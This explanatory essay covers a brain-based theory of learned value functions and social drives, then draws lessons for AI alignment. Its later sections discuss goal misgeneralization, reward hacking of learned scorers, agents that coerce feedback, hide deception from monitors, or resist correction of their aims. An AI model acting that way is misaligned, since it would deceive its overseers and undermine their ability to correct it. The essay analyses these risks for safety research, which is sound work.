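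A predictor that looks only a fraction of a second ahead is of little use for planning a meal. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes argues that connecting it in a loop with the steering subsystem lets it predict further ahead, for example that one will probably eat in the next ten minutes. This process closely resembles temporal-difference learning.

The other predictors can affect choice because the steering subsystem can combine them with the value estimate or overrule it. This would explain the behavior of the salt-craving rats described earlier. Their value estimate for the lever was still negative, but another predictor signaled that salt was coming, and because the rats were short of salt, an inborn circuit could treat that signal as positive.

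In Byrnes's account, emotions involve many inborn reactions and learned predictions of those reactions, which together change how good or bad a thought seems, but emotions are not the value function itself. This is close to Sutskever's suggestion that evolution hard-coded a way for emotions to modulate human values. It also resembles Damasio's theory, but adds the learning signal that Damasio left out.

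Byrnes, in *Social drives 1* (2025), uses the spider example again to explain why the value function is not enough by itself. If the only punishment came from the inborn detector, a person could stop it by shutting her eyes, and she would learn that a spider is harmless as long as she cannot see it. Predictors that trigger the reaction itself make it unpleasant just to believe a spider is nearby, so she stays motivated to get rid of the spider.

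This argument is slightly too strong, because unseen spiders tend to reappear, and an accurate value function would reflect that. Byrnes's other example is harder to explain this way. A woman realizes that a confusing remark someone important made an hour ago was a compliment, and she is immediately delighted. A value function could produce this delight as a prediction error, since her prospects have just improved. But if such compliments never led to anything else she wanted, her estimate of their value should fall over the years until they no longer delighted her. They can keep delighting her if thinking about them is itself rewarding.

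### Shame before a respected colleague

Marblestone's example of a social reaction is his embarrassment at the thought that Yann LeCun might hear him describe LeCun's theory badly on the podcast. Evolution could not have prepared him for podcasts or LeCun, but he expects the thought to make him want to hide, much as an ancestor might have after offending a powerful member of the tribe.

The spider mechanism needs several additions to produce this. Byrnes begins with inborn detectors for human faces, voices, touch and eye contact. He proposes that they all switch on one signal in the steering subsystem, which roughly means "this thought is about another person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when the person is absent, so just thinking of LeCun switches it on.

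Next, the steering subsystem needs some indication of what the other person feels. Marblestone's brain already has a predictor of displeasure, which learned from his own displeasure. Byrnes suggests that when the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment belongs to the other person, and the predictor responds to LeCun's annoyance as it would to Marblestone's. The predictor must not learn at such moments. Otherwise it would learn to stop responding to other people's displeasure, which usually comes without one's own.

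The steering subsystem then turns this into a reward. In simplified form, Byrnes's circuit computes

r = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the bodily arousal the person causes, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose a boss and a neighbor both count as friends (f = 1) and look displeased (p = −1). If a is 2 for the boss and 0.5 for the neighbor, the rewards are −2 and −0.5. If an enemy with a = 2 and f = −1 looks displeased, the reward is +2, which would be schadenfreude.

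Byrnes argues that the circuit behind sympathy and spite also makes Marblestone worry about what LeCun thinks of *him*, because of when it is most active. Eye contact and a direct greeting activate it strongly, and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about you. People therefore learn above all to want others to be pleased with them. Arousal explains why they want this more from some people than from others. Byrnes's nine-year-old son constantly tries to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

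Byrnes says he is very sure of the two subsystems (the crude detectors and the predictors) and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He is much less sure of the particular social circuits, which he calls oversimplified at best, and he doesn't know where in the hypothalamus the signal for another person would be.

### Rewards as the brain's advantage

This work leads Marblestone to suspect that AI researchers have neglected training signals. He told Patel that one can describe a learning system by its architecture, learning algorithm, starting connections and training signals. Researchers like mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicts the next token. Evolution may have built a great many, which train different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages.

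He explains why in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Survival and reproduction are useless as rewards for a young animal, because it would be dead or childless before it could learn from failure. Evolution therefore added rewards for things that usually lead to survival and reproduction, such as warmth, play and exploration. Acorns may be rewarding to a squirrel and faces to a human baby, which would explain why animals with similar learning machinery learn such different things. Rewarding some of the causes of distant success directly is one way to deal with the long horizons discussed earlier, because the animal doesn't have to wait for a value function to trace that success back to them.

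The idea also helps with the problem that the genome is far too small to store what an adult knows. Patel put its size at 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters, with four possibilities each, come to only about 0.75 gigabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. A reward rule can be very short, however, so a thousand of them would take up little space. The thought assessors save even more space by extending a rule for skittering shapes to everything a person later learns about spiders.

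This may explain how people learn the right things, but it explains less about how they learn them from so few examples. A child who badly wants to impress her teacher still has to understand fractions. Patel suggested that artificial networks might instead lack a good way of representing images and sounds, and Marblestone agreed that this was possible. He said the questions can't be separated while nobody knows how the cortex learns.

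### Cell types, mice and flies

If the steering subsystem contains many inborn circuits, its cells should be unusually varied. Genes can connect two neurons without learning by giving them matching molecules, but this requires different types of cell. The cortex needs fewer types because it repeats much the same structure everywhere. In Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, but these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so they would probably have many types of cell even if they didn't train other parts of the brain.

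Marblestone also cites two studies of social behavior in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit, involving different hypothalamic neurons, that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Both studies are good evidence that the hypothalamus can generate social motives. But a mouse can detect company by touch and smell, so its genes may be able to connect the motive to those senses. The studies do not show how a drive attaches to something as abstract as a reputation.

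Fruit flies provide better evidence for many separate predictors. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each signaling to its own compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning associations. Marblestone told Patel that particular dopamine signals train particular groups of cells to predict food or injury. Smell signals go to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn, which Byrnes counts as part of the fly's steering subsystem. So an animal can have both inborn and learned routes, with several teaching signals instead of one general reward.

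A gosling learns to follow whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot. Byrnes suggests that a rough inborn detector for mother-like things trains a more precise predictor during those hours, after which the predictor stops learning. In 1980s experiments that fit this account well, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that damage to one part of the forebrain impaired chicks' learned preference for a particular object but spared their inborn preference for things shaped like a hen.

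Some evidence in humans also supports the step from sight to speech. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told people that they might get an electric shock when a certain colored square appeared. Nobody got one, but the square still made them sweat and activated the amygdala. A sentence can therefore attach a bodily reaction to a harmless shape. The experiment does not show that this happens through a predictor of the kind Byrnes describes, since the participants knew about shocks and could have become afraid by reasoning about them.

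The closest animal parallel to human social drives is the zebra finch described earlier, whose brain rewards it for matching a song it had to learn. A computer model gives some reason to think that simple inborn cues can lead to social concepts. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed that a program that detects when one thing sets another in motion can use those events to learn what hands look like, and then use hands to learn where people are looking.

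### Rival accounts and possible tests

The simplest rival explanation is that people have no inborn wish for approval. A baby depends on other people for everything, and a smiling parent is more likely to feed it than an angry one. An ordinary value function would soon give approval a high value, just as adults come to value money. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that much of what seems inborn in human social thinking comes from culture. She thinks genes supply little more than a friendlier temperament, extra attention to faces and voices, and a powerful general ability to learn. A culture could then teach children whose opinion matters and what counts as disgrace.

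Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives general learning an even larger role. He thinks infants try to predict and control whatever strongly affects them. They begin with their own limbs and soon discover that their parents' beliefs are just as important. Cannell concludes that the pursuit of status is an early result of this general drive and needs no circuit of its own. Byrnes replies that people have no general drive for control, because an infant could not work out which actions would give it more control. He thinks evolution had to supply simpler drives that usually increase control.

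In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons to think the wish for admiration is inborn. Children show it very early, even when admiration brings them no visible benefit. He believes it exists in every culture but varies greatly between individuals, and it seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He would also be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

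None of these reasons is decisive. Every culture has helpless infants, so a learned wish could also be universal. People also differ in how strongly they hold learned values, such as the value of money. Someone who has learned that the approval of prominent people is useful might still want it from a film star who will never do anything for him.

A better test would be whether people want approval less after years in which it brings them nothing else. If the wish for approval is only a learned prediction of other benefits, it should weaken. If it stays just as strong, that would be evidence that approval is an inborn reward. Such people are hard to find, because approval nearly always brings some other benefit.

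Experiments on animals could test the mechanism more directly. Byrnes suggests finding the neurons that detect a face or another sign of company, then tracing their connections to look for the signal that should turn on for every kind of social contact. Researchers could also silence these neurons from birth. On his account, the predictors would then have nothing to learn from, and the animals should grow up with weak or misdirected social drives. If their social drives developed normally, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. It would also count against the proposal if the neurons for a particular social concept were in the same place in every brain, because genes could then connect them to a reward directly.

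Byrnes admits that one could respond to the puzzle by giving up his assumption that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and finds it hard to say what the next experiment should be. Byrnes made at least one prediction that psychologists could test with questionnaires, but he had not checked whether it holds. He predicted that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals such as eye contact would trigger the circuit in them.

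## What learned value functions mean for AI alignment

Engineers who want to give an AI system particular aims are in much the same position as the genome. They can write a reward, but the system learns its own concepts and values. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, can therefore fail because engineers write a reward that differs from what they want, or because the system learns values that differ from the reward.

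Suppose a hotel chain wants contented guests and rewards its booking assistant for five-star reviews. If the assistant starts offering guests a discount for each good review, it earns plenty of reward, and the problem is the reward itself. Now suppose the assistant learned in July that guests like it when it recommends the beach, and it still recommends the beach in January. Guests rightly leave bad reviews, so the problem is what the assistant learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. A system with a badly chosen reward can behave badly and still score well, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal scores badly even on the reward its designers wrote.

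### A critic that is right until the apples change

A value function can fit its training perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere. Take a robot that gets a reward of 1 for picking a ripe apple and 0 for an unripe one. In the orchard where it trains, ripe apples are red and soft, and unripe ones are green and firm. Its critic receives two signals, c for color (3 for red, 0 for green) and s for softness (1 for soft, 0 for firm), and computes

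V = w₁c + w₂s

After each apple, every weight moves in proportion to the error times its own signal. Color sends the stronger signal, so its weight grows three times as fast. Starting from 0, the weights settle at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The robot then moves to an orchard with two new varieties, one that stays green when ripe and one that turns red weeks too early:

| Apple | Where | Reward | Critic's estimate |
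|---|---|---|---|
| Red and soft | training | 1 | 1 |
| Green and firm | training | 0 | 0 |
| Green and soft | new orchard | 1 | 0.1 |
| Red and firm | new orchard | 0 | 0.9 |

In the new orchard, the robot would pick the unripe apples and leave the ripe ones. More practice in the first orchard would not have helped, because the critic's errors there were already zero. Training on a few apples of the new varieties would have helped, because only weights of 0 for color and 1 for softness fit all four rows.

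### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in real networks and called it goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. One of their tests was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

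Other agents made similar mistakes. One that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. Another had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A third got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half of them.

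These agents had critics, so the researchers could check what the CoinRun critic valued. They showed it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value the wall that the coin had always been next to during training.

The policy's goal was apparently to move right, which differs from both the reward and the critic's version of the reward. The researchers built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there. The agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy's goal can differ from the critic's version because this kind of critic is used only in training.

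Later work mostly confirms that variety in training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that coins spread over the last fifth of each level were enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information there and came to pursue the coin.

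Designers cannot always foresee which situations to include, and ordinary training gives rare ones little weight. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 10,000, an agent that always misses it there loses only a ten-thousandth of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result in a level. Regret is at its maximum in the rare level, so a method that selects levels with high regret will keep returning to it. The paper proves that an idealized version of this method is robust. Agents trained with actual versions did better than those trained the ordinary way but sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

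An agent with a wrong goal can still behave consistently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then let each agent choose between two objects at a time, mostly in pairings it had never seen. They summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a single score. For about 90 percent of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar pairs. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color, just as color influenced the apple robot's choices more than softness.

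### Finding the errors in a learned scorer

A program can compute the reward for winning at chess, but nobody can write a formula for good advice. Engineers therefore show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then train the policy to get high scores from this model. The reward is now a learned estimate, with the same kinds of error as the apple critic's estimates.

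Training a policy against such a scorer in effect searches for the scorer's errors. Suppose the scorer is accurate except for one answer in a thousand, which is worthless but scores higher than any good answer. A system that writes four answers and submits the highest-scoring one will submit a worthless answer about 0.4 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers to choose from, it will do so 63 percent of the time, and with 5,000, over 99 percent. Choosing among a few answers improves quality because the scorer is usually right, but choosing among thousands makes quality much worse. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are good.

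In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured this by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. As training moved a policy further from its starting point, its score from the fixed model first rose and then fell, while its score from a second model trained to imitate the fixed one kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, in some cases before the policy has finished its first pass through the training data.

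More human judgments make the scorer better, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. The largest possible average gain, in standard deviations of quality, is

√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given question. If p = 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by less than 40 percent. Engineers can also use the formula to decide when to stop training, because once K exceeds the logarithm, further training cannot raise the limit and may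 lead the policy to exploit the scorer's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the true gain. But if the judge and the smaller models share a blind spot, such as a bias toward confident answers, exploiting it would count as a real improvement in this experiment.

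A policy is less likely to keep exploiting a critic's errors when the critic's reward comes from a reliable source, such as the result of a game. If the policy finds a position that the critic overrates, the result will tend to be worse than the critic predicted, and training on that result corrects the critic. When the reward comes from a learned reward model, the critic is trained to predict that model's scores, including the mistaken ones. Even a critic that predicts them perfectly will pass the reward model's mistakes on to the policy.

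### An account of what there is to learn

Some researchers think human values are a more promising target for alignment than a list of human choices. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects to treating a person's values as a ranking of options, because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. His example is American landowners, who by tradition owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every airplane flight over private land would have been a trespass. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine with data only on people's preference for unlimited ownership could not have predicted that they would give up the airspace quite easily. The prediction would have required information about what people valued about owning land.

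Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded. Each concept takes on a good or bad feeling, which encodes at least part of the brain's value function. He notes that value estimates spread the way fear does. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down an invitation to the zoo, then become anxious about any conversation that could lead to one.

An AI system could use this definition by finding out what rewards a person, from food to moral approval, and then mapping how the person feels about each concept. When faced with something new, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find life under those conditions. Sotala would also have the system judge its own plans by this map, to keep it from rewiring people so that everything pleases them. If the person currently objects to having their brain rewritten, the system must not do it.

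The proposal gives the machine something definite to look for, but the experiments on emotion described earlier show that the signal would be noisy. A machine that inferred values from feelings would conclude that the gamblers in Parr's study cared about a picture that had merely appeared beside a loss they escaped. Sotala acknowledges the related problem that people can want things without liking them. He builds on liking because it seems closer to what matters, but calls this a conjecture.

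Sotala's definition also contains a tension, because he holds that some values last after the reward that created them has gone, which makes them values for their own sake. An ordinary value function would lower its estimates once the reward stopped. Either these values are not value estimates, or something keeps rewarding them, as Byrnes argued about compliments. Sotala wrote that his framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it offers no way to choose between these explanations.

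People's values also conflict, and the order in which a person thinks through the conflicts may determine which values they end up with. Sotala suggests that the system might nudge people toward whichever outcome is easiest to satisfy, if their present values allow it. This would give a machine that is very good at persuasion a lot of freedom to influence people.

### Whether human drives are a success

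In the interview with Sutskever, Patel wondered whether human emotions are an example of alignment that worked. Emotions evolved in a completely different environment but still steer people today, for example towards finding a successful partner. If a simple mechanism in the brainstem can steer the much more intelligent cortex for a lifetime, people might be able to steer machines more intelligent than themselves.

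In the commentary mentioned earlier, Mowshowitz calls the record very mixed. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and emotions still serve that end in some ways but plainly fail in others. He writes that we would be doomed if superintelligent machines were only as faithful to our aims as we are to evolution's. Contraception is the clearest case of emotions failing to serve reproduction. People use it knowing that it prevents children, because they never wanted descendants as such. They wanted sex, love and company, which used to produce descendants reliably.

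Patel describes a success in the step from reward to learned values, since the cortex keeps finding new ways to get what the brainstem rewards. Mowshowitz describes a failure mostly in the earlier step, from natural selection to reward, because the rewards no longer match what evolution selected for. An engineer who repeated the success Patel describes would have a system that pursues its written reward in circumstances nobody foresaw, which is good only if the reward is right for those circumstances too.

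Unlike evolution, engineers can foresee some changes, and they can rewrite a reward in an afternoon rather than over many generations. But rewriting the reward helps only if the system allows it. People would be unlikely to agree to an operation that made them want as many descendants as possible, even if they learned that evolution had selected them for this, and a capable machine might be just as unwilling to have its aims corrected.

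### Better generalization and tired agents

Alignment seems difficult because a system's grasp of human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile. Talking with Patel, Sutskever asked whether both problems might be cases of unreliable generalization, which he considered a fundamental weakness of current models. If machines generalized as well as people, they might keep the values they were taught, but he said nobody knows yet.

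In the apple example, better generalization would help only if it drew on knowledge from outside the first orchard. That orchard fits "pick red apples" and "pick soft apples" equally well, so no method can determine the intended rule from those data alone. A person would do better because they already know what ripeness is and why anyone wants it. A machine with similar knowledge might also guess right, which would narrow the gap between reward and learned values. But this would not fix a badly written reward, and a system that generalizes better would also be better at finding ways to exploit one.

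He also suggested not building an ordinary reinforcement learner. A very powerful system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim might produce results we would not like. He thought people are different because they tire of one reward and turn to another.

Tiring of a reward limits what someone does at a given moment, as when a person who has eaten enough stops eating. But people who know they will be hungry and thirsty again fill pantries, buy farmland and fight over water. A learner with a good value function would likewise predict its future appetites and try to secure the means of satisfying them, even if each appetite were brief. To prevent this, tiring would have to reduce the value of planning for a goal as well as the pleasure of reaching it, and in people it does not reliably do that.

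Sutskever favored giving AI the aim of caring for all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than care for humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too and would model others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. He considered this way of modeling others the source of human empathy. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not put humans first. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

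Byrnes's account of social drives gives a reason to doubt the argument from shared circuits. He argues that a predictor trained on one's own displeasure would stop responding to other people's displeasure unless the brain had a special arrangement to prevent this. If he is right, shared circuits alone would let an AI understand suffering but would not give it a lasting reason to care.

### Lessons from how people acquire values

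Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) starts from the observation that people are the only known minds with human values, so researchers should study how people acquire them. According to the theory, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. A baby who drinks juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees it. As the baby's understanding grows, this reflex develops into a "shard", a small set of tendencies to plan ways of getting juice. An adult has many shards, including ones for friends, honesty and food, and each becomes active in particular circumstances.

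On this view, the reward shapes the learner but does not automatically become its goal. Someone who has never taken heroin may avoid it precisely because they know it would be intensely rewarding, and their current values count against becoming an addict. Designers might therefore not need a reward that is correct in every situation, as long as training builds good values early and the system then acts to preserve them.

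Brown and Young trained most of their agents in two stages, first on one object and then on another. An agent that had learned to value a feature of the first object still valued it after the second stage, even if the second object lacked it. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and whatever was new in the second object much less. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

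Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined the network of one of the maze agents in 2023 and found something like separate shards. The network had several goals that depended on context. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the cheese, and changing them let the researchers partly redirect the agent to a place they chose.

But bad values can persist just as good ones can. If early training teaches a system the wrong value, later training may only weaken it, and may fail to instill the right one because the wrong one already explains the reward. The experiments also use small networks that move toward colored shapes. These networks can't foresee that a reward would change them, as a person who refuses heroin can, so the experiments don't test the claim that good values protect themselves.

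### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Byrnes draws a more pessimistic lesson from the human case. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that powerful AI would come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, and thought they knew roughly how to keep such agents safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agreed with the prediction but strongly disagreed that they knew how to make such agents safe. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, an agent can get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback.

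One answer is that an agent will learn to dislike coercion while it is still too weak to force anyone. Proponents of shard theory hope for something similar. The answer works only if the critic learns that coercion itself is bad, rather than that getting caught is bad. Training doesn't separate the two, because trainers can penalize only the coercion they notice.

Byrnes generalized the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). A machine that could run an innovative company for years would need a way to find the rare actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice. The machine can imitate people, as language models learn to do in pre-training, or search for actions that lead to the outcomes it wants, as reinforcement learners and planners do. Imit
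ation transfers human kindness along with human skill, but search turns innocent aims into extreme ones. A machine that aims to make a human happy would drug the human, and one given a rule against lying would learn to avoid getting caught.

The brain also learns by reward and plans ahead, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the inborn social rewards described earlier. Engineers would have to write an equivalent for AI, and nobody knows how. In early 2026, Byrnes told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he had begun trying to turn what he had learned about the brain into reward functions for machines. When Shapira pressed him for a probability of disaster, he said 90 percent, with many caveats.

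He suggests that engineers could give a machine human-like social and moral drives, perhaps with a weaker craving for status than many people have, and trust it to work out the rest. He presents this as possibly the least bad option. One open question is whom the machine would care about, since compassion felt mostly for other machines would not help us.

The argument is weakest on language models, which Byrnes describes as getting nearly all their abilities from imitation. A reader objected under his post that a model might start by imitating humans and keep human-like goals while reinforcement learning made it more capable. Byrnes answered that such a model would either stay close to what people have already written or come to depend on search and then become ruthless. He also conceded to Shapira that the abilities of language models would have surprised him if he had been made to guess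 earlier. If reinforcement learning caused much of their progress since then, his argument implies that they should become more ruthless as the share of such training grows. Companies could check this by comparing the same model before and after each training stage.

### Reading a critic

An explicit critic would seem to make a system's aims easier to inspect, because engineers can show it a situation and read the value it assigns. Before releasing an agent, they could check how its critic values a future in which someone switches the agent off, or one in which the agent has deceived its supervisors without being caught. Langosco and colleagues did the same on a small scale with their 950 images, and they found a mistake that had not shown up in training, where the agent performed perfectly.

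A critic's value estimates are more useful for predicting behavior when the system uses the critic to choose actions. In LeCun's design, the critic helps determine every choice, so engineers can treat a strange value as a direct warning about behavior. The CoinRun agent did not use its critic when choosing actions, and engineers who inspected the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Many companies train language models without a critic, and probes that look for values inside these models can find estimates that the models do not use.

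Even when a critic does steer the agent, its values need careful interpretation. A critic that assigns a high value to successful deception may have learned something bizarre, or it may be accurately predicting that deception earns more reward under the reward as written. The second finding would be more useful, because engineers would then know to change the reward. A single number also doesn't show what produced it. Langosco and colleagues had to trace which parts of an image raised the estimate before they could see that the wall counted at least as much as the coin. Byrnes's many thought assessors would reveal more, because separate predictions of pain, company or approval would show what kind of good or bad outcome the system expected.

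Engineers would also have to avoid training the system to change the readings. If they trained it until its critic gave deception a low value, they would be using the reading as a learned scorer, and it would have the same weaknesses as any other. The training might make the system averse to deception, or it might only lead the system to represent deception in a way that the critic no longer detected.

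### Learning after release

Inspecting an AI system before release covers only the values it has at that point, not any it learns later. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a superintelligence more as an extremely gifted 15-year-old who goes out into the world and learns to be a programmer or a doctor than as a finished expert. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn every job at once and combine what they had learned.

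Learning after release could repair some mistakes. If the apple robot still receives rewards in the new orchard and occasionally tries a soft green apple, those rewards will correct its critic within a few days. But the rewards would most likely come from customers, sales or a learned scorer, and the system would have far longer to find faults in them than it had in training.

In a thought experiment by Byrnes, millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and have to invent new sciences without any human data. To make lasting progress, they would have to update their own weights and decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would need to select ideas by their results. He expects this to be bad, because the selection would gradually replace what they had absorbed from human writing, including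 its decency.

The two-stage experiments suggest that early values can be more durable than this. Brown and Young's agents kept their first preferences through a second stage of 3 million steps, as long as the first. However, the second stage didn't penalize the old preference, because the preferred shape never appeared. A business that rewarded a system more whenever it misled a customer would penalize honesty every day. A closer test of that case would reward an agent in the second stage for avoiding what it had learned to seek in the first, and measure how many steps the old preference lasted.
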